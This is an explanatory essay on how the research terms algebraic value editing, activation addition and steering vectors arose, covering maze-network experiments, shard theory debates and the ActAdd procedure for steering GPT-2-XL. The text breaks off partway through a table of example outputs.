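# From algebraic value editing to activation addition and steering vectors

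## What the names refer to

Activation engineering is a family of methods for changing how a trained neural network behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it or changing its input. A small group of researchers around Alex Turner introduced the phrase in May 2023. They worked on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Two months earlier, the same group had called its technique algebraic value editing. Later it used the terms activation addition and steering vectors. A common short account of the period is that one name simply replaced another.

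That account mixes together the names of a claim about neural networks, a procedure, a list of numbers, and a class of procedures. Telling them apart requires knowing a little about what happens inside a network.

### Weights, activations and an added vector

A neural network turns an input into an output through stages of arithmetic called layers. The weights are numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

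The group first worked on a maze-solving network with 15 layers and about 3.5 million weights. The network takes a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and outputs a probability for each move the mouse could make. It runs a new forward pass at every step. The group then turned to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. This model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write a paragraph, it runs once for each new token, which is added to the text before the next run.

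GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a transformer has a feature that makes it easy to interfere with. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token itself. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

new stream = old stream + what the layer computed

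In GPT-2-XL, each of these vectors has 1,600 entries. The prompt "I love dogs" has four tokens, counting the marker at the start of every text, so four streams of 1,600 numbers pass through the model's 48 layers. Each layer can also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into a prediction.

Since every layer works by adding to the stream, an experimenter can add something too. The program halts the forward pass at a chosen layer, adds a vector of the right length, and lets the remaining layers carry on with the altered numbers. If *h* stands for the activations at that layer and *v* for the vector, the layer receives

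*h* + *c* · *v*

instead of *h*. The number *c* is the coefficient, which sets the strength of the push, and a negative *c* amounts to subtraction. The chosen layer is the injection layer.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) explained where such a vector can come from using a made-up network with only two activations in its middle layer. The activations are (1, 3) for a maze with cheese and (0, 2) for the same maze without cheese, so the difference is (1, 1). If the mouse is later elsewhere in the maze and the activations are (0, 0), subtracting the difference makes them (−1, −1), and the forward pass continues from there. The real "cheese vector" had 32,768 entries.

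It is not obvious that this should work, since training never exposes a network to activations modified partway through a forward pass. The maze network also lacks a persistent residual stream, which Turner, in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), listed among his reasons for being puzzled that the technique worked there.

Finetuning and prompting, the two usual ways of changing a model's behaviour, don't edit its activations directly. Finetuning trains the model further on new examples, which alters the weights and so affects every later input until the model is trained again. Prompting alters only the input text. *Activation Engineering*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where the group published, defines activation engineering by contrast with these two methods. Adding a vector changes neither the weights nor the text, and it stops affecting new inputs when the program stops adding it. A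 prompt also changes the activations, but only to values that some text can produce, whereas a vector added with a large coefficient probably pushes them to values that no text would produce. Adding a vector also requires access to the inside of the model while it runs, whereas anyone with a chat window can write a prompt.

### The claim and the procedure

The most ambitious name was the algebraic value-editing conjecture, or AVEC. Turner, Mini and colleagues proposed that one can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining, using methods about as simple as adding a "niceness vector" to future forward passes. To get this vector, one runs the model on prompts that lead to nice completions and on prompts that lead to nasty ones, then subtracts the second set of activations from the first.

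AVEC is a conjecture, so it can be true or false, and the group argued about how likely it was. According to Turner, one member objected that if AVEC were true, the maze network should yield more than one working vector. Turner agreed that he would be much more pessimistic if he failed to find another within a day. He found one, the "top-right vector", which draws the mouse towards that corner of the maze. But the conjecture doesn't specify how deep "deeply" is or how many properties make a range, so a few successes could encourage a believer without settling whether it is true.

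Algebraic value editing (AVE) was the procedure of taking a difference between activations and then adding or subtracting it. How well it worked could vary by network and purpose, so it could succeed in language models without settling whether the conjecture was true. Turner treated AVE and the conjecture separately in his forecasts. By 9 March 2023 he gave a 65 per cent chance that AVE could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training, and he added that whether it would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question.

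"Algebraic" refers to the adding and subtracting. "Value" comes from shard theory, a hypothesis about what training does to an agent, and does not mean a number here.

Shard theory holds that a trained agent has several drives, or "shards", rather than one overall goal, and that the situation determines which of them are active and how strongly. When a reader of the first maze post could not see what shard theory had to do with it, Turner answered that agents hold multiple, contextually activated goals; that one can predict which goals a situation will activate from the situations in which training rewarded the agent; and that each goal consists of smaller circuits, "subshards", which a researcher can manipulate separately. If the active goal depends on the situation, the activations should contain information about which goal is active, since that is where the network represents its situation.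 Changing the activations might then switch one drive off and another on, whereas changing a goal that was a fixed property of the whole network would presumably require changing the weights. Turner said that he would not have tried the project without shard theory. That explains where the name came from, but the arithmetic, such as subtracting a cheese vector, does not depend on the theory being right.

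Activation addition is the later name for the procedure. It describes what the experimenter does, which is add to activations, without implying a theory of goals. In *ActAdd*, a short LessWrong post from September 2023, the group announced the new name and called the old one "more theory-laden". The two names had already overlapped in Turner's post on the top-right vector, which uses "algebraic value editing" throughout but has one heading that contains "activation additions". Turner edited that post in April 2023, so he may have written the heading after the post was first published.

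By then the group had a more exact method for language models. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute the vector from a pair of prompts, one expressing the property they want and the other its opposite. They abbreviate the method to ActAdd. In this narrower sense, "activation addition" refers to both how the vector is computed and how it is used.

### The vector and the family

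"Steering vector", the oldest of the names, refers to what the experimenter adds. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced it in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* for vectors that make a small version of GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They found each vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used in training, while keeping the model's weights frozen. Turner's group computed its vectors by subtraction instead.

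The same word fits both because it describes what the vector is for without specifying where it came from. It replaced the group's own vocabulary for the object. In the spring of 2023 Turner wrote of "X-vectors", where X stands for whatever the vector is supposed to affect, such as cheese, the top-right corner, or perhaps one day truth-telling. The word could not strictly have replaced "algebraic value editing", which names a technique rather than an object.

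Turner and colleagues also sometimes used the term "steering vector" loosely. In a table of earlier work, they list under steering vectors a method that adds the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning. Most writers call that difference a task vector. Adding it makes a lasting change to the model itself, so keeping the terms separate avoids confusion.

Activation engineering is the name for the whole family of techniques, but definitions of it vary. LessWrong defines it as any "direct manipulation of activation vectors" inside a trained model. Turner and colleagues at one point define it more narrowly, as creating vectors that change a model's output when added to its forward passes, but a few paragraphs later they also count ablation. Ablation means switching off a component of the network to see what difference it makes, and it involves no steering vector. In the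 maze work, besides subtracting the cheese vector, the researchers set one activation to a fixed high value, which drew the mouse towards a place they had chosen. This is activation engineering under the broader LessWrong definition, although it doesn't use a difference between two forward passes.

The broad definition is more useful because it includes activation addition as one method among several. Contrastive activation addition, a closely related method, uses a steering vector averaged over many pairs of examples (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2024).

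Even the people who coined these terms have mixed them up. In its 2024 demonstration "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic amplified one internal feature until its model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Some time later, Turner commented on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, claiming credit for having foreseen the power of activation engineering, "then called 'AVEC'". But AVEC was a conjecture about what such methods could achieve. Treating it as their former name means counting every success of these methods as a success of the conjecture, even though much of the work steers topic or style, which is far from deeply modifying what a model values.

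### Posts, preprints and dates

The names moved between different kinds of publication. LessWrong is a public forum on rationality and AI, and the Alignment Forum is its sister site for alignment research. arXiv is a repository where researchers deposit papers, usually before peer review, and it keeps each dated version. Conferences run peer review on OpenReview, often making the referees' reports public. A forum post appears as soon as its author publishes it, and readers can object in the comments. A reviewed paper has had to satisfy referees chosen by a conference or journal.

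In April 2023 Turner replaced the word "patch" with "modification" in both maze posts, because "patching" already meant copying activations wholesale from one forward pass into another. He left a note each time, but the current posts are imperfect evidence of the exact terms used in March. Turner and colleagues released the work on GPT-2-XL as a long forum post, then as an arXiv preprint with a summary on LessWrong. They also submitted it to ICLR, a machine learning conference that reviews papers on OpenReview.

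Subramani and colleagues had "steering vectors" in print ten months before the first maze post.

| Date | Publication | Names |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues, paper on GPT-2 | steering vectors |
| 11 March 2023 | First maze post, LessWrong | algebraic value editing (AVE), the conjecture (AVEC), cheese vector |
| 31 March 2023 | Top-right vector post, LessWrong | AVE, AVEC, X-vectors; also "activation additions" in the edited text |
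| 13 May 2023 | Post on GPT-2-XL, LessWrong | activation addition, activation engineering, steering vector |
| 20 August 2023 | First arXiv version of *Activation Addition* | ActAdd |
| 6 September 2023 | Summary of that paper, LessWrong | ActAdd, explicitly in place of algebraic value editing |
| 12 October 2023 | Maze paper, arXiv | "combining forward passes", in the abstract |
| 2 January 2024 | Post on steering Llama 2, LessWrong | contrastive activation additions |
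| August 2024 | Rimsky and colleagues, at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics | contrastive activation addition (CAA) |
| 10 October 2024 | ActAdd paper under a new title, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, arXiv | activation engineering, now in the title |

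## Algebraic value editing in maze-solving agents, and why the name was dropped

### A mouse that learned about one corner

Turner's group used one of fifteen maze-solving networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. During training, the cheese appeared only in a square region at the top right of the maze, and Langosco's team varied the size of that region from one network to the next. Turner's group picked the network whose cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares.

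This network received a reward each time the mouse reached the cheese, and training continued until the mouse did so in nearly every maze. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. At every step the network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, surrounded by solid wall.

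When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top right. In one maze, it reaches a square only three steps north of the cheese, then turns away towards the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* therefore concentrates on mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1 per cent of 2,000 test mazes.

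### Subtracting the cheese vector

To compute a cheese vector, the researchers put the mouse on its starting square at the bottom left and made two pictures of the maze, one with cheese and one without. They ran the network on both and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They then subtracted the same vector at that layer at every later step in that maze.

In the real network, the layer is about halfway through and has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that works as a coarse map of the picture. The vector therefore has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 entries. Turner chose this layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one where something interesting happened.

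A sceptic might call this an elaborate way of deleting the cheese from the picture. On the starting square that is exactly right. If *C* stands for the activations with cheese and *N* for those without it, the subtraction gives

*C* − (*C* − *N*) = *N*,

and the rest of the network computes what it would have computed in a maze without cheese. The researchers' answer was that they went on using the same vector after the mouse had moved. The activations then depend on the new position too, and nothing guarantees that the difference between cheese and no cheese is still what it was at the start.

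The answer is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The network is convolutional, so each layer computes an activation from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer. By the middle of the network, cheese in the centre of the picture can affect 10×10 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in the top-left corner only 5×5. The same limits apply to the mouse. So when the mouse is far enough from the cheese, and also started far enough from it, no activation at this layer depends on both of them. The identity still holds, and the subtraction deletes the cheese. The two operations can differ only when the mouse is near the cheese or started near it.

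The researchers tested the subtraction on the mazes with seeds 0 to 99 (a seed is the number a program uses to generate a particular maze). It lowered the mouse's median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of taking the path to the top right rose substantially, and the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. The probability of taking the path to the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, where it increased by 0.005.

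The group then worried that subtracting the cheese vector might simply be damaging the network, so it instead added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. The mouse's moves became incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector had left the mouse able to find its way to the top right. So the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its size.

Two other results were less expected. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, although it might have been expected to make the mouse more drawn to cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. The vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3, but it worked in seed 795, where the walls are different but the cheese is in the same place. Vectors often worked in a new maze when the cheese was within two squares of its original position in each direction.

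Turner later checked whether he had been lucky in his choice of network. He had deliberately avoided looking at the other fourteen, and he wrote down an 80 per cent probability that the technique would visibly work on at least seven of them. He reports that it worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese. The one trained with cheese always in the same corner square never did, so there was nothing to subtract, and the 2×2 network was a doubtful case because it seldom moved towards cheese. He judged success by eye from a few plotted mazes, which is a looser test than the hundred mazes, but the results make it unlikely that the effect was a quirk of one training run.

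### Adding a corner

Every maze has a top-right corner, so Turner could not isolate the corner's effect by comparing mazes with and without it, as he could with the cheese. He instead used an observation by Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers he was supervising. Many mazes have no path to the top-right corner, and Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly in that direction when the highest square it can reach on the right is closer to the corner. Turner copied an ordinary maze and opened a corridor all the way to the corner in the copy. He left the mouse and the cheese where they were, ran the network on both images, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the copy.

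He gave this idea a 30 per cent chance of working the first time, and it worked. In seed 0 the mouse normally settles in a dead end well below the corner, and adding the top-right vector sends it to the corner instead.

The effect varied irregularly with the coefficient. In seed 0, it was slight at 0.5 and strong at 1. Raising the coefficient to 5 or even 10 changed little more, which surprised Turner, but at 20 the mouse began to prefer moving down and left. Adding the vector often had no effect in small mazes. Subtracting it had practically no effect in the two mazes Turner shows, though one might expect it to drive the mouse away from the corner.

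Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector often worked in mazes with a different layout. The vector from seed 0 drew the mouse to the corner in seed 2, and in seed 28 it produced something more like "go up and then right". In one odd failure, a vector from the small maze of seed 1, added in the large maze of seed 60, sent the mouse competently to the middle of the maze.

Turner also tried both vectors at once, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same forward pass. Each had roughly the effect it had alone, so the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and went to the corner. He called this "stunning", but he showed the result as pictures of arrows in a maze and did not measure how close the combined effect was to the sum of the two separate effects.

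### The conjecture and the odds

A mouse that ignores cheese is a long way from the algebraic value-editing conjecture and its niceness vector, as the group knew. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* acknowledges that the cheese vector may be mostly a neat trick that sometimes works when one obvious feature, such as the presence of cheese, affects what a network does. On the strong hope of subtracting deception from a model, it says "Probably not", followed by "But maybe."

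Turner had written down probabilities early in the project, and he published them with their revisions:

| Forecast | First estimate | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVE works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| AVE does at least as well as an earlier edit that hid buzzsaws from a game-playing agent | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| AVE can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training | 60% | 35% | 65% |

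The buzzsaw edit came from Jacob Hilton and colleagues, who had used optimisation to find a small change that blinded an agent to objects in its game. Turner lowered his first and third estimates because he had looked for other vectors in the maze network without finding them. He lowered the second because the buzzsaw, unlike the cheese, moves around in the picture. Five days later he raised all three because of results he had not yet published, which probably included the top-right vector. For language models, he also cited related work he had just learned about.

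Swings of thirty and fifty points within a week suggest that he was reasoning from very little evidence. The third forecast also does not cover the depth that the conjecture claims. He has since added a note on his website saying that, looking back from 2024, the conjecture "seems true", and he calls it his most successful prediction ever. The experiments he cites there, on GPT-2 and Llama 2, are much better evidence for the forecast than for the conjecture.

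Turner illustrated the idea's appeal with a hypothetical "donut vector" for people. One would record someone's brain activity while they watched television and smelled a donut, subtract their activity while they watched television without the donut, and add the difference back when they were at work. The person would then want donuts. Turner conceded that subtracting brain states probably makes no strict sense. If such vectors also combined cleanly, a designer with *n* of them could include or leave out each one, giving 2ⁿ configurations. With five settings for each vector (add strongly or weakly, subtract strongly or weakly, leave out), there would be 5ⁿ, or almost ten million for ten vectors. The maze vectors fall short of this because each worked only when added or only when subtracted.

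He also invited readers to predict what the group would find in language models. Three who answered gave 85, 90 and 95 per cent that at least one vector would work. They gave "truth-telling" much lower probabilities (50, 10 and 25 per cent) than "love" (80, 70 and 70). The reader who gave truth-telling 50 per cent still thought it harder than the rest, because one could find vectors that made a model less likely to write fiction or describe conspiracy theories without making it more truthful when it had other reasons not to tell the truth. In other words, a vector might change what a model talks about without changing anything that deserves to be called a value.

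### What is algebraic, and what gets edited

Everyone agreed that the researchers were adding and subtracting vectors, but Turner meant more than that by "algebraic". The narrower meaning would apply to any vector added to a network, including the random one that wrecked the mouse's behaviour. Turner described the mouse's attraction to the corner as "highly algebraically modifiable", meaning that a user could add half the vector to increase the attraction a little, or all of it or twice as much to increase it more.

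A commenter on Turner turned this into something one could check. Let *D*(*s*, *t*) be the change in what the later layers compute when the program adds *s* times the cheese vector and *t* times the top-right vector. To say that the vectors compose is to say that

*D*(*s*, *t*) = *D*(*s*, 0) + *D*(0, *t*).

On the evidence Turner had given, this seemed to hold roughly when *s* is negative, *t* is positive and neither is large. But subtracting the cheese vector changes the mouse's behaviour dramatically, while adding it does almost nothing. This badly violates another rule of ordinary arithmetic, that reversing a vector should reverse its effect, so that *D*(−*s*, 0) = −*D*(*s*, 0). The commenter was puzzled by how sharply the effects stop at zero.

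Another reader suggested that the cause was ReLU, a function that networks of this kind apply repeatedly. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so once an input is below zero, lowering it further doesn't change the output. Between these thresholds the network behaves almost linearly, but an addition that is too large may carry it into a region where none of its usual patterns hold. This would explain the flat stretch between coefficients of 1 and 10 and the breakdown at 20. Nobody in the discussion tested the explanation, but the general picture fits what the vectors did, which was to work algebraically over a limited range and mostly in one direction.

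"Editing" fits less well. Elsewhere in machine learning, an edited model usually stays edited, as with the task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues that Turner's group cited as a counterpart to its own work. The mouse, by contrast, goes back to fetching cheese as soon as the program stops subtracting the cheese vector. The network itself is then the same as before, so the maze results don't support the implication that its values have changed. "Editing" also implies a selective change, which the results do support, since the mouse could still find its way around.

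### Blindness or indifference

The problem with the name was the word "value". If a mouse walks past a piece of cheese, it may have stopped wanting cheese, or it may not have noticed it. Subtracting the cheese vector would count as editing a value in the first case, but in the second it would be closer to blocking the mouse's view of the cheese.

Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector works like a blindfold, signaling to the later layers that there is nothing to see at a certain spot, while adding it strongly signals that there is cheese there. This explains why adding the vector does so little, since the network has already detected the cheese. It also predicts that a vector will work in any maze with cheese in the same spot and fail when the cheese is elsewhere, which is what the group found. The researchers had first thought they were adding and subtracting a general motivation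 to get cheese, but they dropped that idea because adding the vector should then have made the mouse seek cheese more.

They also compared the mouse's moves after the subtraction with its moves in a maze from which they had removed the cheese. The moves were practically identical in seed 12 but differed a little in seed 7, so blindness to the cheese cannot fully explain the effect. However, the arithmetic of the convolutional layers allows a small difference when the mouse is near the cheese, without any change in the mouse's goal. Blindness fits less well with a result from the network trained with cheese in a 6×6 region, where adding the vector made the mouse seek cheese more in seed 0. Turner reported this exception, which suggests that the vector's lack of effect when added in the other network may not be general.

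A reader extended the blindfold argument by imagining the subtraction at the first layer, on the pixels, where it would just erase the cheese from the picture. The reader expected the same effect at later layers as long as the network was mainly identifying what was in the image, and thought the layer where the subtraction stopped working would be where planning began. Turner recalled, without having checked recently, that the vector did not really work at layers other than the one he had chosen. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, at least for earlier layers. Their activations depend on smaller patches of the picture, so the subtraction should come even closer to deleting the cheese.

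Turner derived the top-right vector from a visible difference, a corridor to the corner, so it may not represent a value, even though it looks like a better candidate than a vector derived from the presence of an object the mouse was trained to fetch. One commenter proposed that it altered "perception of the world, not its values". A mouse that values going up, going right and finding cheese would head for the corner if it were convinced that a path led all the way there, without any change in its values. The same idea explains why subtracting the vector failed, because removing the signs of a path from a maze that has no such path changes nothing.

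Another commenter was not convinced, arguing that the network presumably uses information about the path to work out how attractive the top right is, and that subtracting the attraction itself should have an effect whether or not there is a path. The two readings therefore imply different results in later layers, where the attraction is more likely to have replaced the raw path information.

The mouse's move to the middle of the maze in seed 60 is some evidence that the vector changed its perception rather than its goal, though this is a single case and Turner did not explain it. The vector came from seed 1, a small maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so the top-right corner of seed 1 is near the image's centre. If the vector had carried a desire for the top right, the mouse should have gone to the top right of the larger maze. It went to the centre instead, as it would if the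 vector carried something like "there is an open path to this spot".

### Channel 55

The same dispute came up over a much smaller piece of the network. Among the channels that the cheese vector affects, Grietzer found that channel 55 has positive activations, usually around 0.6, where the cheese is, and negative ones elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less interested in cheese. Turner then raised a single activation in the channel to about 5.5 at a place he chose, and the mouse often went there. He and Grietzer found eleven channels that track the cheese's location like this. When asked how well this redirection worked in the largest mazes, the team guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, and said that it had not run the statistics.

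The researchers thought they had found a "cheese subshard", a small circuit that formed part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why they didn't call it a belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the mouse's model of the maze.

The group's own test of the eleven channels gives the reader some support. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 0.88 per cent over 30 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26 per cent when it was in a different place. For eleven channels chosen at random, the location of the cheese made no such difference (0.60 and 0.54 per cent). So the original eleven channels carry the location of the cheese.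 Turner thought the effect was weaker than it should have been if they carried nothing else, and suspected that averaging over every square of the maze hides a few large changes among many tiny ones.

Grietzer replied to the reader that several channels record where the cheese is, and that each seems to start a computation that makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to its own bit of cheese-seeking. On this view, each channel links perception to motivation, and it is hard to classify as one or the other.

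Turner questioned the distinction itself. He wrote that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Changing where the network represents the cheese changes the target, so it changes the motivation. A motivation has to consist of something that won't look like a motivation when examined in detail. He expected this to feel strange the first few times, as though the real motivation must be somewhere else.

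The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simple mechanisms but still saw a practical difference. If an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, editing its beliefs can't reliably get it to pet all the cats around it, because no given false belief dependably leads to that kind of behaviour. The reader wanted to reserve "values" for parts of an agent, if there are any, that could be modified to give that sort of control. A member of the team conceded that redirecting advanced systems in this way was probably impractical, and said that the main attraction was learning how training shapes motivation.

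The reader has the stronger argument, at least about the name. Turner is right that any desire in a network would be made of arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that every calculation leading to an action is part of a desire. Hiding someone's car keys changes where they go, but we wouldn't say it edits their values.

### The case for speaking of values

Shard theory gives Turner a reason to use the word "value" beyond the comparison with car keys. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by a Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, explains how rewards build such drives in people. When a friend's smile rewards someone, the thoughts that led to the meeting grow stronger, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* quotes a more technical definition, in which a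 shard of value consists of "contextually activated computations" produced by similar episodes of reward. The maze network got its reward from cheese, and its cheese circuits push the mouse towards cheese in some situations and not in others. By this definition the circuits are shards of value, so interfering with them means interfering with values.

The network receives the whole maze at every step, so the cheese is always in view, yet the mouse often passes it by. Something besides perception must determine how strongly the cheese attracts it. To find out what, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 8,000 runs and tested it on 2,000 more. Using four measurements of distance, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese 83.3 per cent of the time, against 69.1 per cent for always guessing that it would. Cheese near the top right, where the rewards had been,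 attracted the mouse much more strongly than cheese elsewhere. For the same number of steps along the path, the mouse was also less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line.

Turner had predicted the effect of straight-line distance from shard theory before the project began. A network that only maximised its reward would be influenced just by the number of steps to the cheese, since a wall can make nearby cheese slow to reach. Under shard theory, closeness itself can also matter, much as a person who can smell donuts may want one more than a person who only knows the way to the shop. The result is somewhat fragile. After a reader warned that the measurements overlapped, the group refitted the model on 200 random subsets of its variables, and the effect of straight-line distance never changed sign. But in a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance was no longer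 useful in some of the regressions, and the researchers could not explain why.

Turner also argued that no single goal fits what the mouse learned. "Go to the top-right region" would not have earned full reward even in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. A mouse that only wanted cheese would not walk away from it. He concluded that the network has several goals, as shard theory holds. *Team Shard*, his team's page for the MATS research training programme, also credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors, though this does not show that the theory is right. One critic has complained that shard theory mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a collection of rules of thumb.

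Even if the network has shards, the name also implies that the technique edits its values. The statistics suggest that the network weighs cheese differently in different places, and a technique that changed this weighting could fairly be said to edit values. But most of the evidence about the cheese vector suggests that it changes the information to which the network applies the weighting. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that his comparison with donuts might break down here. He explained that when he said the network "wants" a thing, he meant only that something in it steers the mouse towards that thing in certain contexts, and he could imagine changing his mind about whether the top-right vector did even that. The claim to edit values is fairly safe under such a minimal definition, but most people who read that someone has edited an AI's values will take that to mean much more.

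### The withdrawal

Turner's wording had begun to shift by the end of March, while the technique was still called algebraic value editing. In the first maze post, his forecast was about modifying a language model's "values". When he repeated the forecast in the post on the top-right vector, it was about "decision-making influences", such as a tendency to be nice, and he noted that he had changed the quotation for clarity.

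The best-known objection to the name came from Thomas Kwa, in the comments on the group's next long post, about GPT-2-XL. He called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but thought it "overly pretentious" to say that the researchers were editing the model's values when nobody knows what values are. He would not have said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, edits values either. The only connection to values he could see was that the technique modifies something contextually activated, and he found that far too broad. His objection challenges the shard-theory definition of values, because many things in a network depend on context, including its perception of cheese.

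Turner replied that he had phased out the name "for exactly that reason", and that it survived only in the code repository, which he would probably rename, and in some prediction markets that a reader had set up after the post on the top-right vector. Kwa's comment didn't prompt the change, since the post he was commenting on already used the term "activation additions". Turner must have decided to drop the name in the six weeks between the two posts.

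He still hoped the method might be able to change a model's values. In the same discussion, he said he did not know whether activation additions would make only "superficial stylistic edits" or allow people to switch a model's priorities on and off as it ran. The name "algebraic value editing" was hard to keep because it assumed the second outcome, whereas "activation addition" is accurate in either case.

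The group's September 2023 announcement gave a milder reason than Kwa's for dropping the name, calling it "theory-laden". The copy on Turner's own website says "more assumption-laden" instead. "Theory-laden" is less critical of shard theory, since the theory behind a name can be true. "Assumption-laden" is closer to Kwa's objection, which Turner had accepted, that the name took for granted something nobody had established. But Turner also reworded other sentences for his website, so he may have made this change only for style.

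## Activation addition in GPT-2-XL

Turner's group published its GPT-2-XL results on LessWrong on 13 May 2023. In the maze work, each vector was computed from two pictures of the same size, whose pixels corresponded one to one. But two prompts can differ in length and in every word, and much of the new procedure handles those differences.

### The procedure

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the post, wrote the method out as an algorithm. In plain words:

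1. Choose a contrast pair, such as "Love" for the property the user wants and "Hate" for its opposite.
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every position just before the chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the difference by the coefficient.
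6. Start a forward pass on the user's own prompt, pause it before the same layer, and add the result to the streams at the front.
7. Let the pass continue and generate text as usual.

Let *h*ᵢ be the stream of the user's prompt at position *i*, and let *p*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ be the streams of the positive and negative prompts there. The layer then receives

*h*ᵢ + *c* · (*p*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ)

at each position that the padded pair covers, and plain *h*ᵢ everywhere else. The pair is usually shorter than the user's prompt, so the last stream, from which the model predicts the next token, stays untouched. The vector influences that prediction only indirectly, when later layers carry information forward from the altered positions.

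The padding matters because GPT-2-XL treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into two, "H" and "ate". Without padding, the program would subtract the activations for "ate" at a position where it had added nothing.

The group's worked example treats each stream as a single number and leaves out the negative prompt. Just before layer 6, the four streams of "I love dogs" hold −10, 20, 35 and 5. A run on "wedding" gives −10 for the marker that opens every text and 36 for the word, so the steering vector is (−10, 36). With a coefficient of 1, the program adds this vector to the first two streams, and the layer receives −20, 56, 35 and 5. With a coefficient of 2, it adds −20 and 72, and the layer receives −30, 92, 35 and 5.

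A reader asked why the −10 should be added, since it comes from the opening marker and contains nothing about weddings. With a contrast pair, it cancels. A token in GPT-2-XL can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the stream at position 0 is the same for every prompt, and −10 − (−10) = 0 whatever the coefficient. Later positions also cancel until the two prompts differ.

Pairing should also roughly cancel other features the two prompts share, such as being a single capitalised word at the start of a text. The group found that pairing preserved the model's abilities better, and that even subtracting a space helped. Unpaired "Love" at layer 6 with a coefficient of 10 produced rather unloving text. Turner and colleagues show that it also failed at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, where the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk".

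One reader tested the benefit of pairing in a blind comparison of 5 × "Love" and 5 × ("Love" − "Hate"). He judged the unpaired version more loving 15 times and the paired version 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that his evidence came from early tests with other prompts and that he had no experiment to cite. The cancellation at position 0 follows from arithmetic, but the claim that pairing helps further rests on those informal tests.

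### Words for the operation, the object and the family

The group called the operation "activation addition" and the added values "steering vectors". It specified each addition by an extra prompt, a coefficient and a place to add the vector. It said it was coining the term "activation engineering" for the wider family of methods.

"Vector" is a slight simplification, because a steering vector has a separate set of 1,600 entries for each position, so the one for "wedding" has 3,200. In its September announcement, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, the group also called the steering vector a bias, the usual term for a constant that a network adds to its intermediate results. Here the user sets the constant by writing prompts.

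In May, "activation addition" also covered more than the algorithm above. It included unpaired additions and even ordinary prompting, since adding a prompt's initial codes to streams of zeros before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, gives an ordinary run on that prompt. The group concluded that activation additions generalise prompts, but warned against interpreting most of them as prompts.

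### Six vectors and how the group chose them

The post's main evidence, at least for a casual reader, was a series of before-and-after texts. Some of them are very funny.

| Contrast pair | Layer | Coefficient | Opening of the text | Normal continuation | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" | "you're a coward" | "you're a wonderful person" |
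| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | "I want to kill you because you're such a" | a string of abuse | "great actor" |
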